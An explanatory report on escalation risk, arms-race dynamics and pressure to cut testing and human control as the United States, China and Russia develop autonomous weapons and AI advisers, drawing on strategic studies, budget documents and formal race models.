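# Escalation between near-peer rivals developing military AI, and how to design for it

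## What are escalation, near-peer rivals and autonomous weapons?

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. Strategists have studied it since the early Cold War, mostly with human commanders in mind. The United States, China and Russia are now developing weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, along with software that advises commanders. In a war between these countries, both sides would use such systems against each other.

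In a hypothetical case, two rival states claim the same stretch of sea, and each patrols it with an armed, uncrewed boat. One boat swerves to avoid a drifting net and ends up pointing at the other. The second boat's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack, and the boat fires. The first state loses a boat but no people. Its commanders must work out whether the rival meant to shoot and decide whether to shoot back.

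Both boats are *uncrewed systems*, meaning vehicles with nobody aboard, whether or not a person steers them remotely. The second is also an *autonomous weapon* because, once activated, it selected and attacked a target without further human action. An *AI adviser* is a program the commanders could consult that estimates the rival's intentions and recommends a reply. The two states are *near-peer rivals* if their forces are close enough in strength that neither can be sure of winning.

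### Three ways to escalate

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined escalation in much the same way in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). The study, written for the US Air Force, grew out of a 2004 wargame in which escalation surprised both players and controllers. They argued that an act escalates a conflict only if it crosses a threshold that at least one side cares about. In the Second World War, American submarines went from sinking very few Japanese merchant ships to wrecking Japan's economy, but no single step changed the terms of the war. A single missile, however, can cross a threshold that only one side sees. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

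*Deliberate* escalation, in which a state knowingly crosses a line, is the familiar kind. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to try to cripple the British war economy. The United States entered the war far sooner than German leaders had expected.

*Inadvertent* escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it doesn't expect its rival to see as escalatory. In late 1950, UN forces drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and kept going north. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the signal had failed. China intervened, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long thought that China's threshold for intervening was the Yalu, the river on its border with Korea. Later work in Chinese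 records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, much further south.

*Accidental* escalation starts with an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

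The reason to keep these apart is that they need different remedies. A state can deter deliberate escalation by making it look unprofitable. Threats do little about the inadvertent kind, because the other side doesn't know that it is making a choice; it needs to learn where the thresholds lie. Accidents call for reliable equipment, training and clear orders. The remedies can also get in each other's way. (Forces on high alert may deter a rival, and they also have more chances to make a mistake.)

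Autonomous weapons make the line between accidental and inadvertent escalation hard to draw. If the patrol boat fired because its software misread the swerve, the escalation was accidental, because nobody wanted the shot. If it fired because its owner had set it to fire on anything that approached bow-first within a kilometre, the escalation was inadvertent, because the owner gave the instruction deliberately but didn't foresee the rival's reaction. The two cases look identical to the rival. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies the same distinction to American and Chinese weapons, and warns that both kinds of escalation become more likely while the two countries lack a clear way to judge how their systems will interact.

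According to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare. A machine's error may still force leaders to choose between retaliating and looking weak, a choice they would not otherwise have faced, and they may then escalate deliberately.

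### Ladders, thresholds and crisis stability

The best-known image of escalation comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from the first signs of a crisis to all-out nuclear war. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder makes it easier to see that there are many stages between peace and catastrophe, and that rivals might stop at any of them.

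RAND's analysts consider the ladder a poor guide to how conflicts grow. Its rungs come in a fixed order, but nobody can say for certain whether the first bombing of a city with ordinary explosives ranks above or below the first gas attack on a military target. A ladder also represents only intensity, while conflicts can spread to new territory (*horizontal* escalation) as well as intensify through new weapons or attacks on new kinds of target (*vertical* escalation). And climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas escalation can happen by mistake. The analysts prefer the image of a climber crossing the side of a treacherous ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom. They add that accidental de-escalation is essentially unheard of.

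Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can keep a war limited even without a fixed ladder of escalation. They bargain over limits without talking, mostly through what they do and refrain from doing. The limits that hold tend to be ones that both sides can recognise without a conversation, such as a border, a coastline, or the difference between no nuclear weapons and some. "No gas" is easier to agree on in silence than "a little gas", because each side will draw the line for "a little" in a different place.

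Such thresholds exist only in people's heads, so they may be unclear for new technology. Governments have had decades to form views about nuclear weapons and invaded borders, but very little time to form views about an uncrewed boat that fires on another uncrewed boat. They may not know their own threshold for such an attack until somebody crosses it. RAND's analysts made the same observation about attacks on American satellites.

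*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Schelling described it in nuclear terms, calling a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the idea also applies beyond nuclear weapons. When a crisis is stable, two states that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt each other, so war should come only if somebody chooses it. The patrol boats lack this stability if whichever fires first destroys the other, because each owner then has a reason to set its boat to fire early, even though both would prefer that neither fired. Between nuclear powers, stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing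 a nuclear attack.

### Degrees of autonomy

States have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and many debates borrow the American one from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes that year's version, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "a human operator" and that the revision dropped the word "human". The wording may have changed again since, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

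The American categories depend on what the operator does, and technical sophistication hardly enters into them. With remote control added at the bottom, they form a range:

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | Usual shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers the weapon, picks the target and fires | In the loop |
| Human-approved ("semi-autonomous") | Selects a target, or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then attacks | In the loop |
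| Operator-supervised | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can override it | On the loop |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets unsupervised | Out of the loop |

The Pentagon counts the last two rows as autonomous weapons, but one drone can fit more than one row. The clearest example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the Altius as fielded one row higher in the table. That placement depends on a policy, which can be changed much faster than the aircraft.

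Fully autonomous weapons also predate the current excitement about AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, does too. The V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack targets where jamming has cut all radio control. UN investigators described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

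The term "human in the loop" guarantees less human control than most people assume. It fits a pilot who guides a drone all the way to its target, but also an operator who has a few seconds to approve a target that software found. Since the American rules allow a person to approve a "specific target group", it can even include a commander who approved an attack on a formation of tanks twenty minutes before the drones arrived. If the tanks have scattered by then, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and whether anyone's judgement still applies to the shot.

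For conventional weapons, the US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the department's policy neither used the phrase "human in the loop" nor banned autonomous weapons. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the requirement was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The United States did promise in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but that promise covers the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use, not the use of weapons such as drones.

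A more demanding test is *human control*, a person's ability to understand, authorise, limit and stop a system's use of force in time. An operator who can abort an attack without knowing why the software chose the target has only part of this control. Even a full understanding of the system doesn't give the operator effective control if it comes too late to intervene.

An AI adviser is not in the table because it fires nothing. It assesses a situation or recommends military action, and a person decides. Both kinds of software are already in development. The US Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists automatically identifying targets and improving tactical decisions among the projects' tasks. The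 first task can become part of an autonomous weapon, while the second is a form of advice.

In practice the boundary is not always clear. Suppose that both patrol boats are under remote control, and that a duty officer fires because a program ashore predicts that the rival is about to attack. By every definition above, a human is in full control of the weapon, but the judgement that prompted the shot came from software. Just Security points out that it is unclear where, if anywhere, systems that plan and propose whole courses of action fit in the Pentagon's categories.

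### What a near-peer rival changes

Against a weak opponent, a strong state can hope for *escalation dominance*, the ability to make a conflict more harmful to the other side in ways it cannot match. NATO gradually came close to this against Serbia in 1999. RAND's analysts found that even weak opponents usually find some way to hit back. They also noted the irony that dominance is easiest to achieve against states with limited forces and no nuclear weapons, where escalation is least worrying.

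A near-peer rival can respond in kind at each level of force. If one side sinks a boat, strikes a port or blinds a satellite, the other can do the same. When both have nuclear weapons, neither can press an advantage very far without considering how the loser might respond. Planners don't always seem to take this into account. RAND's analysts observed in 2008 that American and Chinese doctrine both favoured surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that both seemed to rest on the assumption that their own side would suppress the enemy's escalation by dominating the fight, which can't be true for both. Fifteen years later, Sacks found that Chinese writings on deterrence still didn't assess which deterrent moves an adversary might see as escalation.

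Because a near-peer rival also has autonomous systems, engineers face a testing problem that mostly doesn't arise in a war against a weak opponent. They can test their patrol boat against their best guess at the rival's boat, but nobody can test the two real boats together, because both governments keep their designs secret. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a defensive system from an offensive one. This feeds the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe.

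The rival is also trying to make the software fail. It can study how a weapon picks its targets and then feed it decoys or false signals, or hack it. It can also jam the radio link used for remote control, which gives the weapon's owner a reason to let it continue on its own, as the V2U reportedly can. A success rate from a test range, or from a campaign against an enemy with no jammers, is therefore weak evidence of how the same weapon would behave against a capable opponent that has spent a year studying it.

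The term "near-peer rivals" usually refers to the United States, China and Russia. It is loose and reflects an American point of view, since it generally measures other countries against the United States. RAND's analysts wrote in 2008 that no nation could rival American power across the full range of nuclear and conventional forces, a judgement that is now dated, at least for China. Sacks prefers "Great Powers". The White House speaks of "adversaries and strategic competitors" and wants "technical overmatch", meaning superiority over them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) names only the United States and China as the major drivers of the most advanced AI work. Russia trails both countries in AI and wealth, and its army has been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 without a decisive victory, but its nuclear arsenal is comparable to the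 American one and it has used autonomous weapons in combat.

Much of the disagreement over the term "near-peer" disappears if it describes a pair of states in a particular place. China does not need to match the American navy in every ocean to leave Washington unsure of winning near Taiwan. India and Pakistan could likewise be near-peers of each other, though nobody calls them near-peers of the United States.

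## Are the major powers in a military AI arms race?

The American military budget is growing at a rate that political scientists associate with arms races, and an official budget document refers to winning one in AI. China's published military spending is growing much more slowly, and Russia's has surged mainly because of its war in Ukraine. The term "arms race" therefore only partly fits. The older idea of a security dilemma fits better, and it explains how governments could end up in a race that none of them wanted.

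### The security dilemma

Suppose both states that own the patrol boats want only to keep the waters they already hold. After a tense winter, one of them doubles its fleet. It has no plan to attack, but its neighbour sees only twice as many armed boats and buys more of its own. The first state has spent a lot of money and now faces a bigger fleet than before.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes the *spiral model*, in which misreading a rival makes the problem worse. Leaders know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, they conclude that it can't be acting out of fear, so it must be planning an attack. They buy more weapons, and the rival's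 leaders reason about them the same way.

Jervis thought that some rivalries fit a *deterrence model* rather than the spiral. In this model, the rival does want to expand and sees restraint as weakness. The two models imply opposite policies. Reassurance may calm a frightened rival but tempt an aggressive one, while a show of strength may deter an aggressive rival but alarm a frightened one. Governments rarely know for certain which kind of rival they face.

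The security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that installs fixed coastal guns protects its harbours without threatening its neighbours, who can see that the guns can't be moved. An armed patrol boat is more ambiguous, because it can guard one coast or raid another.

Software adds to the ambiguity. An uncrewed boat that waits for an operator's approval might choose its own targets after an update. Satellites can count boats at a pier, as they could count Soviet missile silos, but they can't detect a software update. Even if a government let its rival read the code, it could replace that code the following week.

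### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the action and reaction of an arms race as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of armament, usually measured by spending.
- *t* is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which the two levels change.
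- *k* and *l* are reaction: how strongly each state responds to the other's arms.
- *a* and *b* are restraint: how strongly the cost of a state's own arms holds it back.
- *g* and *h* are grievance: the push to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. A negative value means goodwill.

Suppose two identical states have reaction 0.2, restraint 0.3 and grievance 1, with time measured in years. When both have 5 units of arms, reaction adds 1 unit a year, grievance adds another 1 and restraint takes away 1.5, so each side's arsenal grows by half a unit a year. At 10 units, reaction and grievance together add 3 and restraint takes away 3, so the build-up stops. If both sides overshoot to 15, they drift back down to 10.

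If reaction rises to 0.4 and the other values stay the same, each side grows by 2 units a year when both have 10 units, and by 11 when both have 100. Restraint is never enough to stop the growth, whose rate falls towards 10 per cent a year but doesn't drop below it.

| Years after both sides start from zero | Arms of each side, reaction 0.2 | Arms of each side, reaction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
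| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

If both sides have grievances, the build-up levels off only if the product of the two restraint numbers exceeds the product of the two reaction numbers (*ab* > *kl*). Even when this condition holds, one state that reacts strongly can make both sides level off much higher. If the first state reacts at 0.4 and the second at 0.2, they level off at 70 and 50 units instead of 10 each.

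Being unable to see what a rival's software can do can have the same effect as nervousness. Suppose both states react at 0.2, but each therefore assumes its rival's arms are double their real level. Each state then responds to the rival's real arms as if its reaction were 0.4. A rivalry that would have settled at 10 now grows without limit, although neither side has become more hostile.

The states in the model never plan ahead or negotiate, and Richardson himself conceded that the equations describe what people would do if they didn't stop to think. A single number stands for all of a state's weapons, so the model treats coastal guns the same as bombers, and a better drone the same as a second drone. Domestic politics enters only as part of a fixed grievance, and war doesn't appear in the equations. Nobody has trustworthy values of *k* or *a* for the United States and China, so the model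 can't forecast where their rivalry is heading, though it can show why a small change in fear or secrecy might matter.

### What the three powers are building

The Trump administration has requested $1.45 trillion in fiscal year 2027 for the Department of War, its name for the Department of Defense. According to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), $54.0 billion of this would go to autonomous and remotely operated systems, and another $58.5 billion to AI and to networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Of that $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion is for government-owned computing, which the department wants in order "to win the AI arms race".

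Most of the drone money belongs to a programme named Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides its $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | $4.5 billion |
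| Staff, training and exercises | $4.3 billion |

A Chinese analyst with good satellite pictures could roughly check the first line. The fourth line would change what the vehicles can do without changing how they look. The same document also requests $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but says the details are classified, so the request doesn't help Beijing judge which actions the spending is meant to deter.

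In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicted hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to be working at a basic level, but the Pentagon wants Congress to grant some of the command's powers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

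Some headline figures exaggerate the speed of the change. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the office that manages the drone effort would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. But a Pentagon official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* said the request pulls together uncrewed programmes from across the department. The office would also have up to five years to spend the money.

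Congress may not provide the money. All of the Drone Dominance funding and the $46.0 billion for computing are in a $350 billion part of the request that depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare Senate majority pass a budget bill. Republicans lost both chambers in the November midterms. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since accepted that reconciliation is probably no longer possible and is looking for "different vehicles". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

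China publishes much less, and its announced defence budget, which has grown by roughly 7 per cent a year recently, has no separate line for AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from procurement records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is now badly out of date. The hardware is easier to see, and the military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

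Russia is developing its systems in combat. Its Lancet attack drones carry commercial Nvidia computing modules that help them recognise targets in the last phase of flight, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. These ties, and the battlefield lessons that pass between the Chinese and Russian programmes, make it difficult to treat the two as separate competitors of the American one.

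Each side presents its own programme as a response to its rivals. In its budget documents, the US lists deterring China as a main aim and says rivals' drones and missiles have outpaced American munitions production. Russia blames NATO. A research fellow at a Chinese laboratory, writing in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, blames an American "accelerationist" approach for pushing the world towards a race without guardrails. The fellow points out that China told a UN arms-control forum in 2021 that it rejected the pursuit of absolute military advantage, but doesn't mention any Chinese weapon.

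Both governments in a spiral and an aggressor would talk this way, so the statements can't show which of Jervis's models applies.

The best-documented example is Replicator, an American programme announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, largely for a possible war over Taiwan. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, wanted China's leaders to weigh up aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, supports the programme as necessary for Taiwan's defence but predicts that it will worsen the security dilemma. Beijing could see the weapons as provocative and respond by building more autonomous weapons of its own, as well as systems to defeat the American ones. China might then outproduce the United States, because it has a huge commercial drone industry and lower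 costs.

Replicator also shows how a rival may react to a programme that is smaller than advertised. According to DroneXL (2026), a Washington Times review in November 2025 concluded that the Pentagon had apparently fielded hundreds of systems by the target date, not thousands. The exact number is secret, so a cautious Chinese planner would have had to prepare for the advertised thousands.

### Does "arms race" fit?

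Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the major powers were not in a military AI arms race. His two main objections to the term were that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that states were spending too little on its military uses to qualify as an arms race.

The comparison of AI with electricity still suits data centres and office software, but it suits one-way attack drones much less well, because they are weapons that can be counted and the Pentagon wants millions of them.

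Scharre assessed spending using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of at least two states at once. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies, and their rivalry, rather than domestic causes, must drive the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 per cent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and linked policies. But an outside estimate put American military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

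American spending has since crossed Wallace's line. The Department of War puts its total budget at $861.9 billion in 2025 and $1,009.1 billion in 2026, a rise of 17 per cent before inflation. Almost all of that came from a one-off law, and the regular budget grew by only 1 per cent. What happens in 2027 depends on Congress:

| Possible 2027 budget | Total | Change from 2026, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
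| Full request | $1,450 billion | +44% |
| Regular part of the request only | $1,100 billion | +9% |
| Cap of $1 trillion | $1,000 billion | −1% |

*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) attributes the idea for the cap to the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee.

Even the full request wouldn't make this an arms race in Wallace's sense, because China's official growth of about 7 per cent is above his normal range but below his threshold. (China's published budget omits some spending, so actual growth could be faster.) Russia's growth is abnormal, but a war is driving it. Some of the American increase also has domestic causes. The $350 billion request includes $36 billion mainly for barracks and other facilities. It also includes $113 billion for an industrial base whose recovery the Department of War links to a "once-in-a-century revival of American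 industry".

Growth in the whole budget may be the wrong measure, though. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before 1914, and a race in drones could take place within a flat budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would have to decide how many expensive traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones. AI and its command networks already make up about 4 per cent of the 2027 request. That is a large increase on Scharre's 0.7 per cent, although the comparison overstates the change because the older estimate covered research and development, while most of the new money would buy computing.

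Scharre's spending objection is therefore much weaker for the United States than it was in 2021. It survives mainly because published figures show no similar rise in Chinese spending, and better data on China could overturn it.

Scharre's case for calling the rivalry a security dilemma doesn't depend on budgets. He borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself and may even deter it. The harm comes from how the rival responds. In the First World War, Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered from gas, and neither gained much from it.

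Scharre fears that a contest in speed would have the same result. If one side lets machines make decisions faster, the other may feel that it has to follow, even if the machines decide badly, until commanders on both sides can no longer keep up with their own forces. Such a contest could require little spending, since faster decisions may need only new software and fewer human approvals. Scharre also warns that militaries may skimp on testing if they believe they are in a race.

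### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace set his threshold for an arms race to test whether disputes that follow one are more likely to end in war. He examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Those figures depend heavily on how Wallace counted. He counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. When the political scientist Paul Diehl recounted the evidence in 1983 with different rules, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in the data began without one. However the disputes are counted, a correlation between arms races and wars wouldn't show that the races cause the wars, because states that expect a war buy weapons for it.

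Later research suggests that the relationship between the two countries matters more than the build-up alone. A 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, found that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. Such rivalries make up about 5 per cent of pairs of states but account for a disproportionate share of the world's wars. The United States and China clearly have a rivalry of this kind.

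Kempkey and colleagues mostly study smaller wars, such as civil and proxy wars, and ask whether they make a war between great powers more likely. Smaller wars could do this, among other ways, by fueling an arms race. Armies try out AI-enabled weapons in a war like Ukraine's, and the results impress other governments, which hurry to match them. The researchers consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of such weapons. They are much less sure that faster racing makes great-power war more likely, and call that effect "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

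Much of their doubt concerns whether AI favours attack or defence. If leaders believe that it favours attack, each has a reason to strike first. The war in Ukraine arguably suggests that it favours defence, because cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured assaults. It is hard to know how far this applies to Taiwan, where an attacker must cross a sea and the defender's allies must cross a much larger one. Drones would help the defender if they sank an invasion fleet, but they could also sink the allied ships coming to help.

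The Cold War is the obvious example of an arms race that did not end in a great-power war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and backed opposite sides in dozens of smaller conflicts, but never fought each other directly on a large scale. Kempkey and colleagues credit careful management for this and don't take it as proof that the danger was low. That management depended partly on leaders having hours to decide and on communication channels that had taken decades to build. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before they could rule out an attack.

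## Does rivalry lead states to cut testing and human control?

Rivalry gives states a reason to field weapons before they finish testing them, and to remove human approvals that take time. In mathematical models, this can happen even when both sides would prefer to be careful. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy openly puts speed first, but there is little public evidence that less-tested weapons have reached the field. Militaries also have their own reasons to want weapons that work and stay under control.

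Each patrol boat's owner could spend another year testing how the boat reacts to drifting nets, but the rival owner might use that year to field a faster boat.

### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this choice into a model. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but noted that the model also fits other races with a large prize for finishing first. It has five rules:

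- Chance gives each team a *capability* between 0 and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a *safety level* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins. At enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

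The teams adjust their safety levels until neither can do better by changing its own, which is known as a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose capability can run from 0 to 2, one team has 1.5 and the other 1.2, and both know this. Enmity is 1, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If both take full precautions, the leader wins by 0.5 to 0.2. But the other team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7, so the leader has to cut too. The leader is secure only once its safety level is down to 0.3, because its score is then 1.2, which the other team can't beat even with no precautions. At that level, the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

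At enmity 0.5, the teams stop cutting safety earlier, when the leader's safety level is 0.6. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its own level below 0.3, and a victory with less than a 30 per cent chance of success is worth less than 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets half the value of a 60 per cent chance of success, which is 0.3. The weaker team therefore has no reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

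How much care the teams take also depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can guess that it is probably ahead and take more care. In this example, at enmity 1, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the leader chooses 0.75. If the teams don't know their own capabilities either, cutting safety improves their chances too little to be worth the risk, and both take full precautions.

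| What each team knows | Chance of disaster for this pair, enmity 1 | Average for all pairs, enmity 1 | This pair, enmity 0.5 | Average for all pairs, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 42% | 40% | 23% |

The zero-risk results depend on how much skill matters. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1, cutting corners has a larger effect, and at enmity 1 even teams with no information face a 50 per cent risk. With the original capability range and enmity 1, adding a third competitor raises the three average risks to 33, 50 and 53 per cent.

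In this model even the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a probability:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, and *m* is *decisiveness*, or how much a lead matters. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more.

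The change also reverses much of the result about knowledge. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and unless the race is highly decisive, this benefit outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close. In one worked case, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only when *m* is above about 6. Drones are probably well below the top of that scale, since a slightly better targeting program is unlikely to decide a war and the rival can update its own. If so, secrecy about autonomous weapons is more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it.

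Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race for long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. The case shows that bluff and secrecy can speed up a build-up. It provides little evidence about safety, because it concerns how many missiles each side had rather than whether either side skipped tests.

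In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model rivalry between states that can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that a bitter rival that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it may have to gamble to win. Making a technology safer can also backfire, since states may respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have thought too risky.

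### Does human control lose the race?

Those models treat safety as a single number. A simulation from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), includes human control more directly. It models a leading nation and a rising one. The leader starts with a bigger economy, more and better autonomous systems, and faster procurement, but the rising nation's economy grows faster.

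The main feedback loop is a security dilemma. Each nation estimates the size of the other's autonomous force, and may be wrong by about 25 per cent. It then decides how large a margin of superiority it wants and orders more systems. The other nation sees these systems and tries to match them. The size of each nation's economy and its personnel costs limit how much it can buy. Progress in AI, the supply of scientists and access to parts such as chips determine how good the new systems are.

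The researchers ran the model 5,000 times with different starting values, simulating 30 years each time. They counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent within five years. The winner was the nation with the more effective autonomous force at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the leader won | Other runs the leader won |
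|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both nations cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| The leader obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Both obstruct each other | 0% | no races | 97% |

(Obstruction means measures such as chip embargoes, luring scientists away and propaganda. The model ignores what these would cost, or how the other side might retaliate outside the arms race.)

In the races that the rising nation won, the leader needed more people to operate its systems. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that a leader whose ethical standards require more human control risks losing, and suggest it may be wise to reconsider those standards.

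The model's set-up largely determines that conclusion. It represents ethics only as more operators per system and longer training. The two nations never fight or negotiate, so no operator ever stops a mistaken attack or prevents a war. More human control could therefore only make the leader's position worse. The leader has other handicaps, including slower economic growth and a large stock of ageing systems, and it won races only when it bought new systems faster than its rival.

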